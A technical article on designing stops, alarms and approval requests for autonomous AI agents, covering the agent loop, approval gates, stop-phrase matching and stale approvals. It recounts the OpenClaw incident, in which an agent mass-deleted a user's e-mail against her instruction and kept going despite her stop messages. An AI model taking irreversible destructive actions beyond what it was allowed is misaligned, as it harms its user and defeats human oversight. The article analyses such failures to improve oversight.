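# Alarm and interruption design for autonomous AI agents

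## The agent loop and the ways a person can enter it

An autonomous AI agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying a database or sending messages. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, reads that text, carries out the actions it specifies, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next action. This cycle, the agent loop, can repeat hundreds of times on a single instruction, often with nobody watching each action. People can enter the loop by halting the agent, or by responding when the agent or a monitoring program alerts them. Alarm and interruption design covers both, as well as what happens to the work while people decide what to do.

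### The loop, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the user's instruction into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

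Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of its documentation for Claude agents, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits the code and reruns the tests, then reports that they pass. It makes tool calls in the first three passes through the loop and produces only text in the last.

Anthropic's documentation uses "turn" for one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything from a user's message until control returns to the user. To avoid confusion, a step here is one request to the model plus the tool calls that result, and a run is the whole sequence from the instruction to the end.

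The pseudocode below condenses two published versions of the loop. One is from *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a harness for agents on a user's own machine. The other is from *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents Thea, a harness for robots. Neither listing shows a check for a stop command or a place for messages typed during the run, so the lines marked A and B are additions. They follow options from the catalogue of harness design decisions in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026).

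```
history = [instruction]
repeat:
    if the person has pressed stop: end the run            # A
    add messages the person typed since the last step      # B
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the person; end the run              # C
    for each call in reply:
        decision = check(call)      # allow, ask or deny   # D
        if decision is ask:
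            decision = wait for the person's answer        # E
        if the person has pressed stop: end the run        # A
        if decision is deny:
            add "refused, not performed" to history
        else:
            result = run(call)                             # F
            add result to history
    if the step limit or budget is used up: end the run    # G
```

A person can enter at A with a stop, at B with a correction, at C by reading the final message and replying, and at E by answering a question about one action. Software guards D, where it inspects a proposed action before it runs, and F, where it can monitor the action and read the result. The limit at G applies without anyone stepping in. Anthropic's documentation describes caps on steps and spending, neither of which is set by default, and Thea halts the loop after too many failures.

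Point B is weaker than it looks. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that the Copilot command-line agent makes exactly one call to the model in each pass and sends the full conversation with it. The model therefore receives anything new, including a person's objection, only with the next request. If someone types "wait, not those files" while a command is deleting them, the message waits in a queue until the command has finished.

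Most of the engineering effort goes into D. Agentao assigns every proposed call one of three outcomes (allow, prompt or deny) by working through its rules in a fixed order. It applies absolute prohibitions first, then refuses any call that would change data if the agent is in read-only mode. It then applies the denials set for this run, followed by the rules of the host application and of the current permission mode. If no rule matches, the tool's own setting determines whether a person must confirm. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) also places argument validation, policy rules and human approval at this point. The position matters because a call refused here has not yet changed anything. Jin and colleagues name commands that delete, overwrite, send or publish as the irreversible cases, and a check made after one of these has run can only report it.

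The check belongs in code because a model can misread a prompt instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", and a hostile web page can cause it to ignore one. Jin and colleagues therefore don't treat natural-language instructions as a security boundary. The model proposes an action, and the harness determines whether it runs. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction. In Thea, rules that nobody should trust the model to follow go into hooks, pieces of code that run before or after a tool call and that the model cannot skip.

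A refusal at D or E, such as clicking "deny", blocks one action but does not stop the agent. The harness writes the refusal into the history and the loop continues. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Who interrupts whom

People use the word "interruption" for three events: a person stops the agent, the agent asks a person something, or a monitor warns a person about the agent. A monitor is software or a second model that watches the agent's actions and can block them or raise an alarm.

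| Event | Who starts it | What it depends on | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The person | Someone is watching and sees the problem | Ends; no new action may start |
| Question from the agent | The model | The model registers its own uncertainty | Waits for the answer |
| Alarm from a monitor | Software outside the model | A rule or a second model recognises the problem | Waits or continues, depending on the design |

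A stop is a person's instruction that ends the current run, after which no new action may start. The two lines marked A are not enough to guarantee this, because a command may already be running when the person presses the button. A pause also halts the agent but keeps its state so the run can continue later.

The route a stop command takes matters as much as its wording. In Qoder, another coding agent, the application and the agent exchange two kinds of messages, according to Qoder's *How it works*. Agent messages carry the user's input, the model's text and the tool results. Control messages carry interruptions and permission decisions, with an identifier that matches each response to its request. An interruption sent as a control message travels out-of-band, which means it bypasses the model and its message queue. If the user types "stop" into the chat, the word travels as an agent message,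 and the agent halts only if the model reads it and complies.

An alarm is a message from the agent or a monitor that alerts a person that a decision or intervention may be needed. An approval request is an alarm that holds one proposed action until a person allows or refuses it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal assistants, separates approval requests from the agent's own questions. When the agent tries to use a tool that requires consent, the harness halts at that tool call, records the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale, and sends them to the user. When the agent asks a question, the harness also halts at the tool-call boundary, then returns the user's answer to the model as if it were a tool's output.

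A permission request and a question from the agent both put a box on the screen while the agent waits, so they look much the same to the person, but they fail in different ways. The permission request appears whenever a call matches a rule, whether or not the model detects anything odd about the call. The agent's question appears only if the model detects that something is unclear, so it won't appear when the model is confidently wrong.

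Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, shows how much the first two events differ in real use. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a "turn" here is a whole run), while experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand (E in the pseudocode) to stepping in when something goes wrong (A).

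People and the agent also stopped the work for different reasons. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). The agent most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to seek approval or confirmation before an action. Claude itself sorted these reasons, from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. Anthropic warns that the agent may be asking needless questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and the figures don't show how many of the stops were warranted. The comparison doesn't include alarms from monitors.

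### Questions that wait and notices that do not

Thea gives its robots two tools for reaching a person. With query_user, the robot asks a question and waits for the answer. Wang and colleagues intend this tool for choosing among objects that look alike, confirming a borderline action, or getting permission before the robot touches something personal. The robot can use notify_user to tell the person, without pausing the loop, that a long action is starting, that something unexpected has happened, or that it can't do the task.

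By the definition above, a notice that something unexpected has happened is an alarm because the person may want to step in, but a notice that a long action is starting is not, because nobody has to respond to it. The designer has to choose whether an alarm blocks the loop or leaves it running.

While a blocking question is unanswered, the action it concerns cannot run and so cannot do harm, but the agent loses time waiting. Joshi points out that schedules and other programs also start runs, and that an approval request addressed to nobody waits forever. The remedy in Joshi's catalogue is for an unattended run to immediately refuse any action that would need approval and record that nobody was there. Joshi marks this rule as believed rather than tested.

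A notice does not pause the agent, so a person who wants to intervene must act quickly. The relevant response time runs from the start of a problem to the moment an intervention takes effect, and it includes noticing the message, understanding it, and reaching a control that works. If the agent takes an irreversible action seconds after the notice, the person will not have time to prevent the damage.

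### An agent deletes test accounts

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete the test accounts from a company's customer database. The agent searches for accounts with "test" in the name or e-mail address and finds 40. Three have paid orders from the past month, so they may belong to real customers. The model's next tool call would delete all 40.

- With a stop, the engineer, who happens to be watching, sees the list and halts the run. If the command has not started, all 40 accounts survive, and the job needs a fresh instruction. If it has started, some accounts may already be gone.
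- With an approval request, the harness holds the command and shows it to the engineer. All 40 accounts stay in place until an answer comes. If the engineer refuses, the refusal goes back to the model, which can propose a shorter list.
- With a notification, the engineer gets a message that three of the accounts have paid orders, and the deletion runs anyway. An engineer who reads the message ten minutes later needs a backup, and a stop button is no use.

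The value of an approval request depends on what it shows. A request that reads "Run database command?" blocks the deletion until someone responds, just as one that mentions the three paying customers does, but a busy engineer could easily approve the vaguer request.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule about when an agent should call a person can cause needless interruptions or miss real problems. In a modified version of the example, the agent deletes the 40 accounts one at a time, and there is a fourth real customer. This customer is on a free trial, has never paid for anything, and has an account that looks just like a test account.

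If a rule requires approval for every deletion, the agent sends 40 requests, 36 of them needless. If the rule covers only accounts with paid orders, the agent sends three requests, all useful, but deletes the trial customer's account without asking. If the rule never requires approval, the agent deletes all four customers' accounts. The usual measure is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a human or automated reviewer refuses. If the engineer answers every request correctly, the three rules catch four, three and none of the four dangerous deletions.

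The engineer's attention is not constant. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who click through so many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is alarm fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alarms because most of them need no action. The same page says that switching off every permission prompt is unsafe in most situations.

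The balance is hard to strike because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its programming interface, Anthropic judged that 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about one in 125. An agent that asked before every call would ask about roughly 124 reversible calls for every irreversible one, and most irreversible actions are proper anyway, such as sending an e-mail that a customer is waiting for. An agent that never asked would nearly always be right, but it would not stop before deleting the four customers.

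## Stopping an agent from outside

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent to go through her e-mail inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It began deleting her mail, and she could not stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and her screenshot of the conversation, which shows when she sent each message:

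- 6:00 PM: she asks what is going on and whether the agent can describe what it is doing
- 6:01 PM: "Do not do that"
- 6:02 PM: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03 PM: "STOP OPENCLAW"

Meanwhile the agent kept posting the commands it was running. One had the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail on a keep list. Another had "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop the agent. The agent deleted hundreds of e-mails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary.

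Yue's limit on the agent and her order to stop were separate safeguards, and both failed. The limit existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and she sent the order as a chat message. If the limit had worked, the agent would have asked before deleting anything. If only the stop order had worked, the deletions would have ended at about 6:01, after some of the mail was gone.

### A limit kept only in the conversation

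Yue's request ended with "don't action until I tell you to", and this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to fit the model's input limit. She reports that her instruction to wait was lost in that step, so the model carried on without it.

Joshi describes two ways to keep instructions from being lost when a conversation is summarised. The harness can rebuild standing rules from their source files after every summary, and it can carry over the person's typed messages word for word, up to a size cap. One huge pasted text can still fill the cap and push other messages out. Joshi also found that when a person makes a decision by clicking an option, the harness stores it as a tool result, and the summary drops it. The proposed test runs a conversation three times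 through a summariser that deliberately drops material, then compares the surviving rules and messages with the originals.

Carrying over Yue's typed message would have kept it in the model's context, but the model would still have had to follow it. A harness rule at point D of the loop that held every delete command for approval would have worked regardless of what the summary dropped.

### A stop sent as chat

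OpenClaw already had an out-of-band stop. Code in the harness compared each incoming message with a short list ("stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit", "interrupt" and the command "/stop") and aborted the run on a match, without consulting the model. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change the project released within days of Yue's post, shows the old and new lists. The old comparison ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required the whole message to match an entry.

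None of Yue's three orders matched an abort command in the harness code. If her copy ran this code, it would have aborted on the single word "stop" but treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation, even though both would have travelled from the same phone through the same app.

A message that didn't match joined the queue. openskynet, a fork of the project, preserves older documentation in which the default queue setting is "collect". With that setting, the harness holds any message that arrives during a run and delivers it in a new turn after the run ends. In a note titled *streaming and queue mode*, a user describes the same default and complains that there was no way to redirect an agent partway through a series of tool calls. Yue's account doesn't show which setting she used. If it was the default, the model received none of her orders while it was deleting the mail, and the OECD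 entry's statement that the agent "ignored her commands" is misleading.

The project first responded by adding 14 phrases to its list of stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", which nearly match two of Yue's messages. The same change made the harness ignore punctuation at the end of a message when comparing it with the list. Before the change, the project's own tests required the harness to treat "stop please" as chat. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) also list her remaining message, "do not do that", and stop words in at least nine other languages. The project's update feed (OpenClaw, 2026) dates that release to 25 February.

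A longer list of stop phrases still misses most of what a frightened person might type, such as "Stop deleting my e-mails." The project kept the matching strict. A looser rule that halted the agent at any message containing "stop" would also halt it when someone asked it to stop a web server and restart it. A dedicated button avoids the guesswork, and OpenClaw's web interface has one, but a person in a messaging app can only type.

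The project later changed the default queue setting as well. In the current default, "steer", the harness tries to pass a new message to the model during the run. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* sets out the timing for its built-in runtime:

- A tool call that is already running finishes first.
- If the model asked for several calls to run one after another, the harness checks for a waiting message between them and skips the calls that have not started.
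- If the model asked for several calls to run in parallel, they start together and all of them run.
- The model receives the person's message with its next request.

Steering would have added Yue's objection to the model's input between batches of deletions, but stopping would still have depended on the model's response. According to the same documentation, a natural-language request to stop, whether queued or steered, does not confirm that the work has stopped. Authorised stop commands use a separate cancellation path that reports the actual outcome.

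### What the definition settles

By definition, no new action may start after a stop, so the time of the stop must be defined. The person gives the command, the harness accepts it some time later, and the last effect of the run may come later still. The guarantee can only begin when the harness accepts the command, because it cannot act on a command it has not recognised. Yue gave her first order at 6:01, and nothing suggests that the harness ever accepted it.

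The definition also covers only the start of an action, so it doesn't specify what happens to one already in progress. Five cases show where it is incomplete.

| Situation when the harness accepts the stop | Does "no new action may start" settle it? | What the harness also has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A command is already running | No, because it started earlier | Kill the command and everything it launched, or report that it is still running |
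| An approval request is on screen | Yes, the action has not started | Withdraw the request and refuse a late "allow" |
| Helper agents are working | Only if their actions count as part of the run | Pass the stop on to every helper |
| A failed request to the model is waiting for a retry | Yes, if a request to the model counts as an action | Cancel the wait and the retry |
| Another system has already received an instruction | No, because the action is out of the harness's hands | Report it, so that someone can ask the other system to cancel |

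The last row is the hardest. Suppose the agent has told a mail service to send a message in ten minutes, or has started a job on a remote server. Killing every process on the user's computer would stop neither the message nor the job. Cancelling them requires a new instruction, which a stopped agent is no longer allowed to send. Either the user has to send it, or the harness needs a fixed cancellation routine that runs without the model.

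### Five guarantees

Joshi splits the requirement into five clauses on a single card and labels each according to the evidence for it. Three are "Tested", which means that a check of the clause passed in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. Two are "Open", which means either that the question is unresolved or that the clause turned out to be false in Crewroom and Joshi had not yet fixed it.

The first rule, tagged Tested, is that once the harness accepts a stop, it starts no tool and sends no new request to the model. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can break this rule. If one model reply contains three deletion calls and the person presses stop during the first, the other two still run. Checking before every tool start and every model request prevents most of these failures, but a stop can still arrive in the brief moment between the check and the start. The harness therefore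 has to treat the check and the start as one indivisible operation, so that a stop comes either before both or after both.

Retries can also send new requests after a person has been told that the agent stopped, and these are harder to notice. When a model service is overloaded, the harness waits and tries again. In one set of Joshi's trials, with the service refusing every request, Crewroom sent 18 requests in six bursts over about 260 seconds. Most of that time was spent waiting, so a person who pressed stop would probably have done so during a wait. If the code handles the stop as another failure, it may retry or switch to a backup model, and either would send a new request.

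The second clause, also Tested, requires the harness to withdraw every open approval request. Otherwise someone can stop the agent, return an hour later, click "allow" on the old request and start the action. The withdrawal must not look like a refusal to the model. Joshi lists a case in which the model is told that the person denied the action and that it should not retry, when the person only wanted the run to end.

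The third clause, also labelled Tested, covers helpers, which are agents that the main agent starts to do part of the work. Stopping the main agent must also stop its helpers, and the helpers' records must show who stopped them. A command that a helper started early can keep running after the stop, so Joshi's proposed test starts two helpers, stops the main agent and checks that no process is still running.

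OpenClaw's stop command also stops the agent's helpers and clears queued messages. Its reply includes how many helpers it stopped. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, when someone aborts a whole session, the harness cancels the waiting turns before the active run, because ending the active run first could start the next item in the queue.

The fourth clause requires that anything the harness later reports to the model about the stop be true. Joshi separates actions that did not run, did not finish, were not refused by anyone, or were stopped by another agent. The distinction affects what the agent does next. If the record shows that a payment did not run when it went through, the agent may pay again in the next run.

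Under the fifth clause, the program itself should run its clean-up code and then exit with the status code its documentation promises. By convention, exit code 0 signals success. If a script launches an agent to prepare a software release and the agent exits with 0 after someone stops it, the script may publish the half-prepared release. Joshi tags the fourth and fifth clauses Open because a trial showed that both are false in Crewroom.

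### A command that outlived the stop

In that trial the agent was running a 30-second command. Four seconds in, the harness received Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for interrupting a program in a terminal. It immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command finished and took effect. The harness waited for it, then exited with code 0 after about 30 seconds. All three trials had the same result.

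Crewroom sent no new requests to the model, so it kept the first guarantee throughout and met the bare definition of a stop. But if the command had been deleting customer accounts, it would still have deleted all of them, and both the person and the model would have had a record showing that the deletion was aborted.

The usual remedy is to kill the whole process group. The operating system groups a command with the other processes it launches, so one signal reaches them all. This can also kill a long job that a person started in an earlier turn and wants to continue, so Joshi's rule is that a stop should kill only the current turn's processes.

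Killing the harness itself worked better. When Joshi killed Crewroom four seconds into a 30-second command, the command stopped too in all three runs. After the restart, the harness sent the model a message that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. But Joshi has seen commands continue after other harnesses crashed, and in 15 of 88 Crewroom runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after the program exited. Going to the machine and closing the program, as Yue tried to do, therefore may not stop everything the agent started either.

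A harness also has to record that the person stopped it. If it keeps a crash-recovery marker and doesn't clear it after a deliberate stop, it will resume the unwanted work when it restarts. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a new message under the "interrupt" setting aborts the current run, and the harness does not resume that run after a restart.

Joshi tests a stop by replacing the model service with a script that can hold a reply open, then stopping the agent at each phase of its work, including waiting for the model, receiving its reply, running a tool, waiting for approval and waiting to retry. Joshi repeats the approval case and one other thirty times because their failures depend on timing. One of Crewroom's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

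This evidence is thin. One author wrote the checklist, built the product (a private application) and scored it without a second rater. The Ctrl-C trials used a scripted stand-in for the model and ran without a window, so they don't show what happens when someone clicks the application's Stop button. Three identical results show that the fault was repeatable under those conditions, but not how common it is in other harnesses.

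The stop path gets regular use. Over about three weeks of one person's work with Crewroom, Joshi counted 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that ran to completion. A fault in stopping would affect ordinary corrections as well as emergencies.

### How often the loop must check

If the harness checks for a stop request only between steps, the wait depends on step length. When every step takes T seconds and the request arrives at a random moment, the wait averages T/2 seconds and never exceeds T.

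Steps vary in length, and a stop request sent at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long step than a short one. The average wait for the current step to end is E[T²] / (2E[T]), the mean of the squared step length divided by twice the mean step length. Suppose an agent's steps last two seconds nine times out of ten and 60 seconds the tenth time. The average step is 7.8 seconds, but the average wait for a stop is about 23 seconds. A harness that seems responsive during short commands can therefore be slow to stop during the long command that worries the person watching.

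In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured what an agent loses when it can change course only at such boundaries. They propose a model in which actions and observations occur independently on a shared timeline, divided into small units called ticks, so an observation can arrive while an action is under way.

One experiment simulates a patrol in which an agent travels between checkpoints and carries out a routine at each one. Alarms go off at distant checkpoints and expire if the agent doesn't deal with them in time. One version of the agent can interrupt its work at any tick, while the other can reconsider only when it has finished its current module, such as handling a checkpoint. Both versions follow the same movement rules and respond to alarms in the same way.

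| | Can break off at any tick | Can reconsider only between modules |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms dealt with | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Alarms expired | 8.0% | 47.1% |
| Average ticks per alarm | 10.9 | 14.4 |

The gap is so large because Li and colleagues made the checkpoint routines about as long as the alarm deadlines. An agent that had just started a routine often finished it too late. With much shorter routines, the same restriction would have produced a smaller gap.

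A second version split each routine into phases and penalized the agent for breaking off partway through one. The agent that could interrupt a phase learned when interrupting was worth the penalty. In one of the two phase layouts, 36.5% of its alarms expired, compared with 64.4% for the agent that could switch only between phases. Hand-written interruption rules fell in between, at 45.4% for the more elaborate set and 51.6% for the simpler one.

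Li and colleagues also tested a language-model assistant that had to write a long document while urgent e-mails arrived. They compared three ways of noticing the e-mails, with 1,000 simulated episodes for each method and task layout. When the document was a single long task and the assistant checked for e-mails only after finishing it, 59.8% of e-mails missed their deadline. Checking at fixed intervals reduced this to 42.6%, and receiving each e-mail as an event the moment it arrived reduced it to 31.5%. With these two faster methods, the document's completion score fell only slightly, from 1.000 to about 0.98.

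Dividing the document into milestones also helped the assistant that checked for e-mails only between tasks, cutting the share it missed from 59.8% to 46.7%. Milestones did not help the assistant that checked at fixed intervals, which missed 44.4%. Shorter steps therefore partly compensate for a harness that cannot interrupt a step.

The patrol alarms and the e-mails are both tasks for the agent to carry out. Neither experiment includes an order to halt, so the results apply to stops only by analogy. Like an alarm or an e-mail, a stop that arrives during a long step has no effect until the step ends, and by then it may be too late. However, the patrol agent had to learn whether an alarm was worth the interruption, whereas a harness should carry out a stop without weighing it against the work in progress.

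The best way to handle a stop is with code that listens all the time, runs separately from the agent loop, and can act while a tool is running. In the pseudocode of the agent loop, the two checks marked A are a fallback for anything the listener misses. The harness must also end the running command. Crewroom registered Ctrl-C at once, in the middle of a command, but still let the command finish. The time from pressing the button to the last effect has three parts: delivering the stop command to the harness, waiting until the harness detects it, and ending whatever is already running. In Yue's case the delay came from the first or second part, and in Joshi's trial all of it came from the third. The time a person takes to notice the problem adds to the total delay.

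OpenClaw now has an option between sending a message and stopping the run. While a steering message is waiting, the web interface shows a "Send now" link that interrupts the running tools without ending the run, so the model can act on the correction immediately. This works only for tools that can stop safely. If a tool is waiting for an update on a background command, the link ends the wait, but the command keeps running.

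### A stop is not an undo

A stop limits what an agent does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. If Yue's order at 6:01 had worked, the mail deleted before then would still have been missing from her inbox. Reversing an action takes another action, such as moving a message back from the trash or restoring a database from a backup. Some actions can't be reversed, such as sending an e-mail that a customer has already read.

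The effect of a stop depends on how the interrupted command works. Suppose the agent is deleting the 40 test accounts from the earlier example, and the engineer stops it halfway through. If the command deletes the accounts one by one, around 20 are gone. If it deletes them in a single database transaction, which takes effect only when the whole set is complete, cancelling it before then leaves all 40 in place. If the agent has already handed the deletion to the database server, the server may delete all 40 even if the engineer kills the agent's process.

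Killing a command can also do damage. A program killed while rewriting a file may leave the file half old and half new, and one killed while moving records between two databases may leave some records in both or in neither. It can be safer to let such a command reach a consistent point and stop there. Until then, the engineer should see that the command is still finishing, because a label reading "aborted" would be false.

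Before anyone can repair the damage, they need to know which actions took effect. In Joshi's card on crash recovery, the harness logs every action that could change something before starting it, and logs each result before showing it. After an interruption, the harness marks any logged action without a recorded result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Joshi found that an action that had never started could also get this label after a crash. The label is then inaccurate, but it still prompts the agent to check before trying again. The false "aborted" in the Ctrl-C trials instead gives the agent a reason to repeat something it has already done.

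After an agent is stopped, a person or a new run should repair the damage. If the stopped agent tries to do it, it is taking new actions and may be working from the same misunderstanding that caused the damage. Saving the agent's state lets it continue its work later but does not restore accounts it deleted. Those can be recovered only if someone prepared beforehand, for example by having the delete command move accounts to a holding area for 30 days or by taking a backup before the agent began.

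## Pausing for an answer and resuming

An agent may wait a few seconds or a week for approval. If the wait is only seconds, the harness can keep the run in memory. Over a week, the machine may restart, someone may update the program, and the data the agent was working on will probably change. The harness then has to rebuild the run from storage and work out whether the action awaiting approval still makes sense.

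### From the held call to the answer

In the earlier example, an agent has found 40 apparent test accounts, three of them with paid orders, and has proposed one command to delete them all. Pausing for the engineer's answer takes six steps:

1. The harness holds the call before any part of it runs.
2. It saves the call and the state of the run to storage that survives a restart.
3. It sends the engineer a request with its own identifier.
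4. It waits.
5. When an answer arrives, it looks up the identifier and checks that the request is still open.
6. It runs the call or writes the refusal into the history, and the loop continues.

The saved record might look like this:

```
request:  R-118
run:      customer-cleanup
call:     delete_accounts([40 account numbers])
reason:   3 accounts have paid orders
asked:    Monday 14:05
status:   open
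```

The harness saves the record before it sends the request, because if it crashed between the two steps in the opposite order, the engineer could answer a request that the harness has no record of. The record lists the account numbers instead of the search that found them, since the same search could match different accounts by Wednesday. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business software that saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment, then resumes from that snapshot so that the parameters cannot change in the meantime.

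In the same design, the agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and an estimated wait, and can do other work until the answer arrives. One risky call therefore doesn't stop the whole session, but the agent may change things that the held call depends on. If it merges duplicate customer records while the deletion is waiting, one of the 40 numbers in the deletion could end up belonging to a real customer.

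A process that is only waiting can also appear to have crashed. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that Amazon's AgentCore service ends a session after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the health check.

### Four designs

Software frameworks divide this work differently. Genkit is Google's open-source agent framework, and its *Agent interrupts* describes pauses. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers approvals in workflows that the company hosts. PermissionBridge is the approval component of *SemaClaw*. LangGraph, a widely used framework that LangChain documents, builds an agent as a graph of steps called nodes.

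| Design | Where the state waits | How an answer finds its request | What runs after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genkit | The session's history | Tool name and reference | The original tool again, or nothing if the answer itself is the result |
| Cloudflare | A hosted workflow | Workflow identifier | The next step of the workflow |
| PermissionBridge | The agent's live session | Request identifier | The held call, as proposed or as the person changed it |
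| LangGraph | A saved checkpoint | Thread identifier, plus an interrupt identifier if several are open | The whole node again, from its first line |

Cloudflare's design suits the longest waits because the workflow can stay paused for months without an agent running. PermissionBridge suits a person who is chatting with several agents at once, because one bridge serves all of them and a button in Telegram or on a web page can resume the same waiting call. Any activity by the user extends the session, so someone who reads slowly doesn't lose it.

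LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer only if the developer has set up a checkpointer, the component that saves the state. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) points out that without one, a case that pauses for review can never finish. The answer must also carry the original thread identifier, because a new identifier starts an empty thread.

The designs differ on whether the person may edit the action. PermissionBridge and LangGraph allow edits, so the engineer could take the three paying customers off the list and approve the other 37 deletions. Genkit requires a restarted tool's input to match the original exactly, which stops a tampered client from getting approval for 40 deletions and sending back 4,000. A harness that accepts edits should run its permission rules again on the edited call, because it has only checked the original arguments.

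The harness also has to apply the answer at the point where the call runs. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested two kinds of review in Deep Agents, a harness from LangChain. Batched review asks about all the calls in a model reply together and records a rejection as a message, which a router is supposed to enforce. On routes that skipped the router, batched review failed in four of six runs. Three calls ran before anyone was asked, and one ran after the rejection had arrived. Per-call review applies the answer immediately before each call runs, and it worked in all nine runs, including six on those routes. The runs used scripted models and replies, so they show that batched review can fail this way but not how often users encounter the failure.

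### The database changes during the wait

Suppose the engineer removes the three paying customers from the list on Monday, and the agent sends a new request to delete the remaining 37. One of the 37 places an order on Tuesday, and the engineer approves the request on Wednesday. The approval is reasonable given the evidence in the request, but the deletion would now remove a paying customer.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often approvals go stale in five simulated control systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. A fixed rule approved each action, so every approval was correct when given. Eight simulator steps later, the same rule would have rejected between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approved actions, depending on the system.

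Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time. In simplified form:

> steps an approval stays valid = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

If a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, currently loses 6%, and its loss rate has recently changed by about one percentage point per step, an approval stays valid for four steps. The system drops an approval that takes eight steps to arrive and uses a fallback instead. With this filter, the share of stale approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Part of the drop could come from rejecting more actions overall, and a sudden change can still make an approval stale sooner than estimated.

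Answering faster doesn't always solve the problem. In two of the simulators, the rule's verdict had changed for nearly half of all proposed actions after a single step, and that share barely rose afterward.

The formula doesn't carry over well to customer accounts. An account either has a paid order or it doesn't, so there is no distance from the limit to measure. The harness can check the account again instead. In *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, a person's approval updates the recorded state rather than directly authorising the action. The system then evaluates the action again with the same rules. LangChain likewise tells developers to re-read prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause.

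The harness should check the 37 accounts for new orders and delete the accounts in one database transaction that locks them, so that no order can arrive between the check and the deletion. It can then ask about the changed account separately. A saved snapshot guarantees that Wednesday's call has Monday's arguments, but it doesn't replace this check because its risk assessment also dates from Monday.

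### An earlier action runs twice

When a LangGraph run resumes, the node that paused for an answer starts again from its first line. Suppose the node e-mails account holders to warn them that their accounts will close, then pauses for an engineer's approval. After the engineer approves, the node sends all the e-mails again before it reaches the saved answer.

LangChain advises putting such actions after the question or in their own node. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Setu objects that splitting nodes feels like "ceremony forced by the runtime". Setu found an internal flag that is set when a node resumes, but it is also set when the framework retries a failed node, so it can't reliably distinguish the two.

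When Xia and colleagues put several tasks in one Deep Agents node, resuming repeated tasks that had already finished. Splitting them, so that the harness saved each call as a separate task, prevented the repetition. Tools need the same care under the July 2026 release candidate of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to a proposal from Agent Client Protocol, the client supplies the person's input and then retries the original request, so the tool could repeat any work it did before asking.

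Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Deleting 37 specific account numbers is idempotent, provided that nobody reuses the numbers, but sending an e-mail or issuing a refund is not.

The hardest case is a crash after the harness sends a command but before it records the result. Joshi's "outcome unknown" label means the agent should check before repeating the action, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) argues that checking alone can't guarantee that the action runs exactly once when its effects may appear late. In the paper's simulated mail service, sent mail takes 120 seconds to appear in searches. If the agent searches after 30 seconds and finds nothing, it can't tell whether the e-mail still needs to be sent or was sent and hasn't appeared yet.

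An idempotency key is a unique label that the harness attaches to an action and saves with the pending call. A service that supports these keys performs the action at most once per key and answers any repeat with the original outcome, so the harness can keep resending until it gets a reply, without guessing whether an earlier attempt worked. Some services, including the study's mail service, don't accept keys. The study counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge was still charged twice.

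### An old approval reaches a new request

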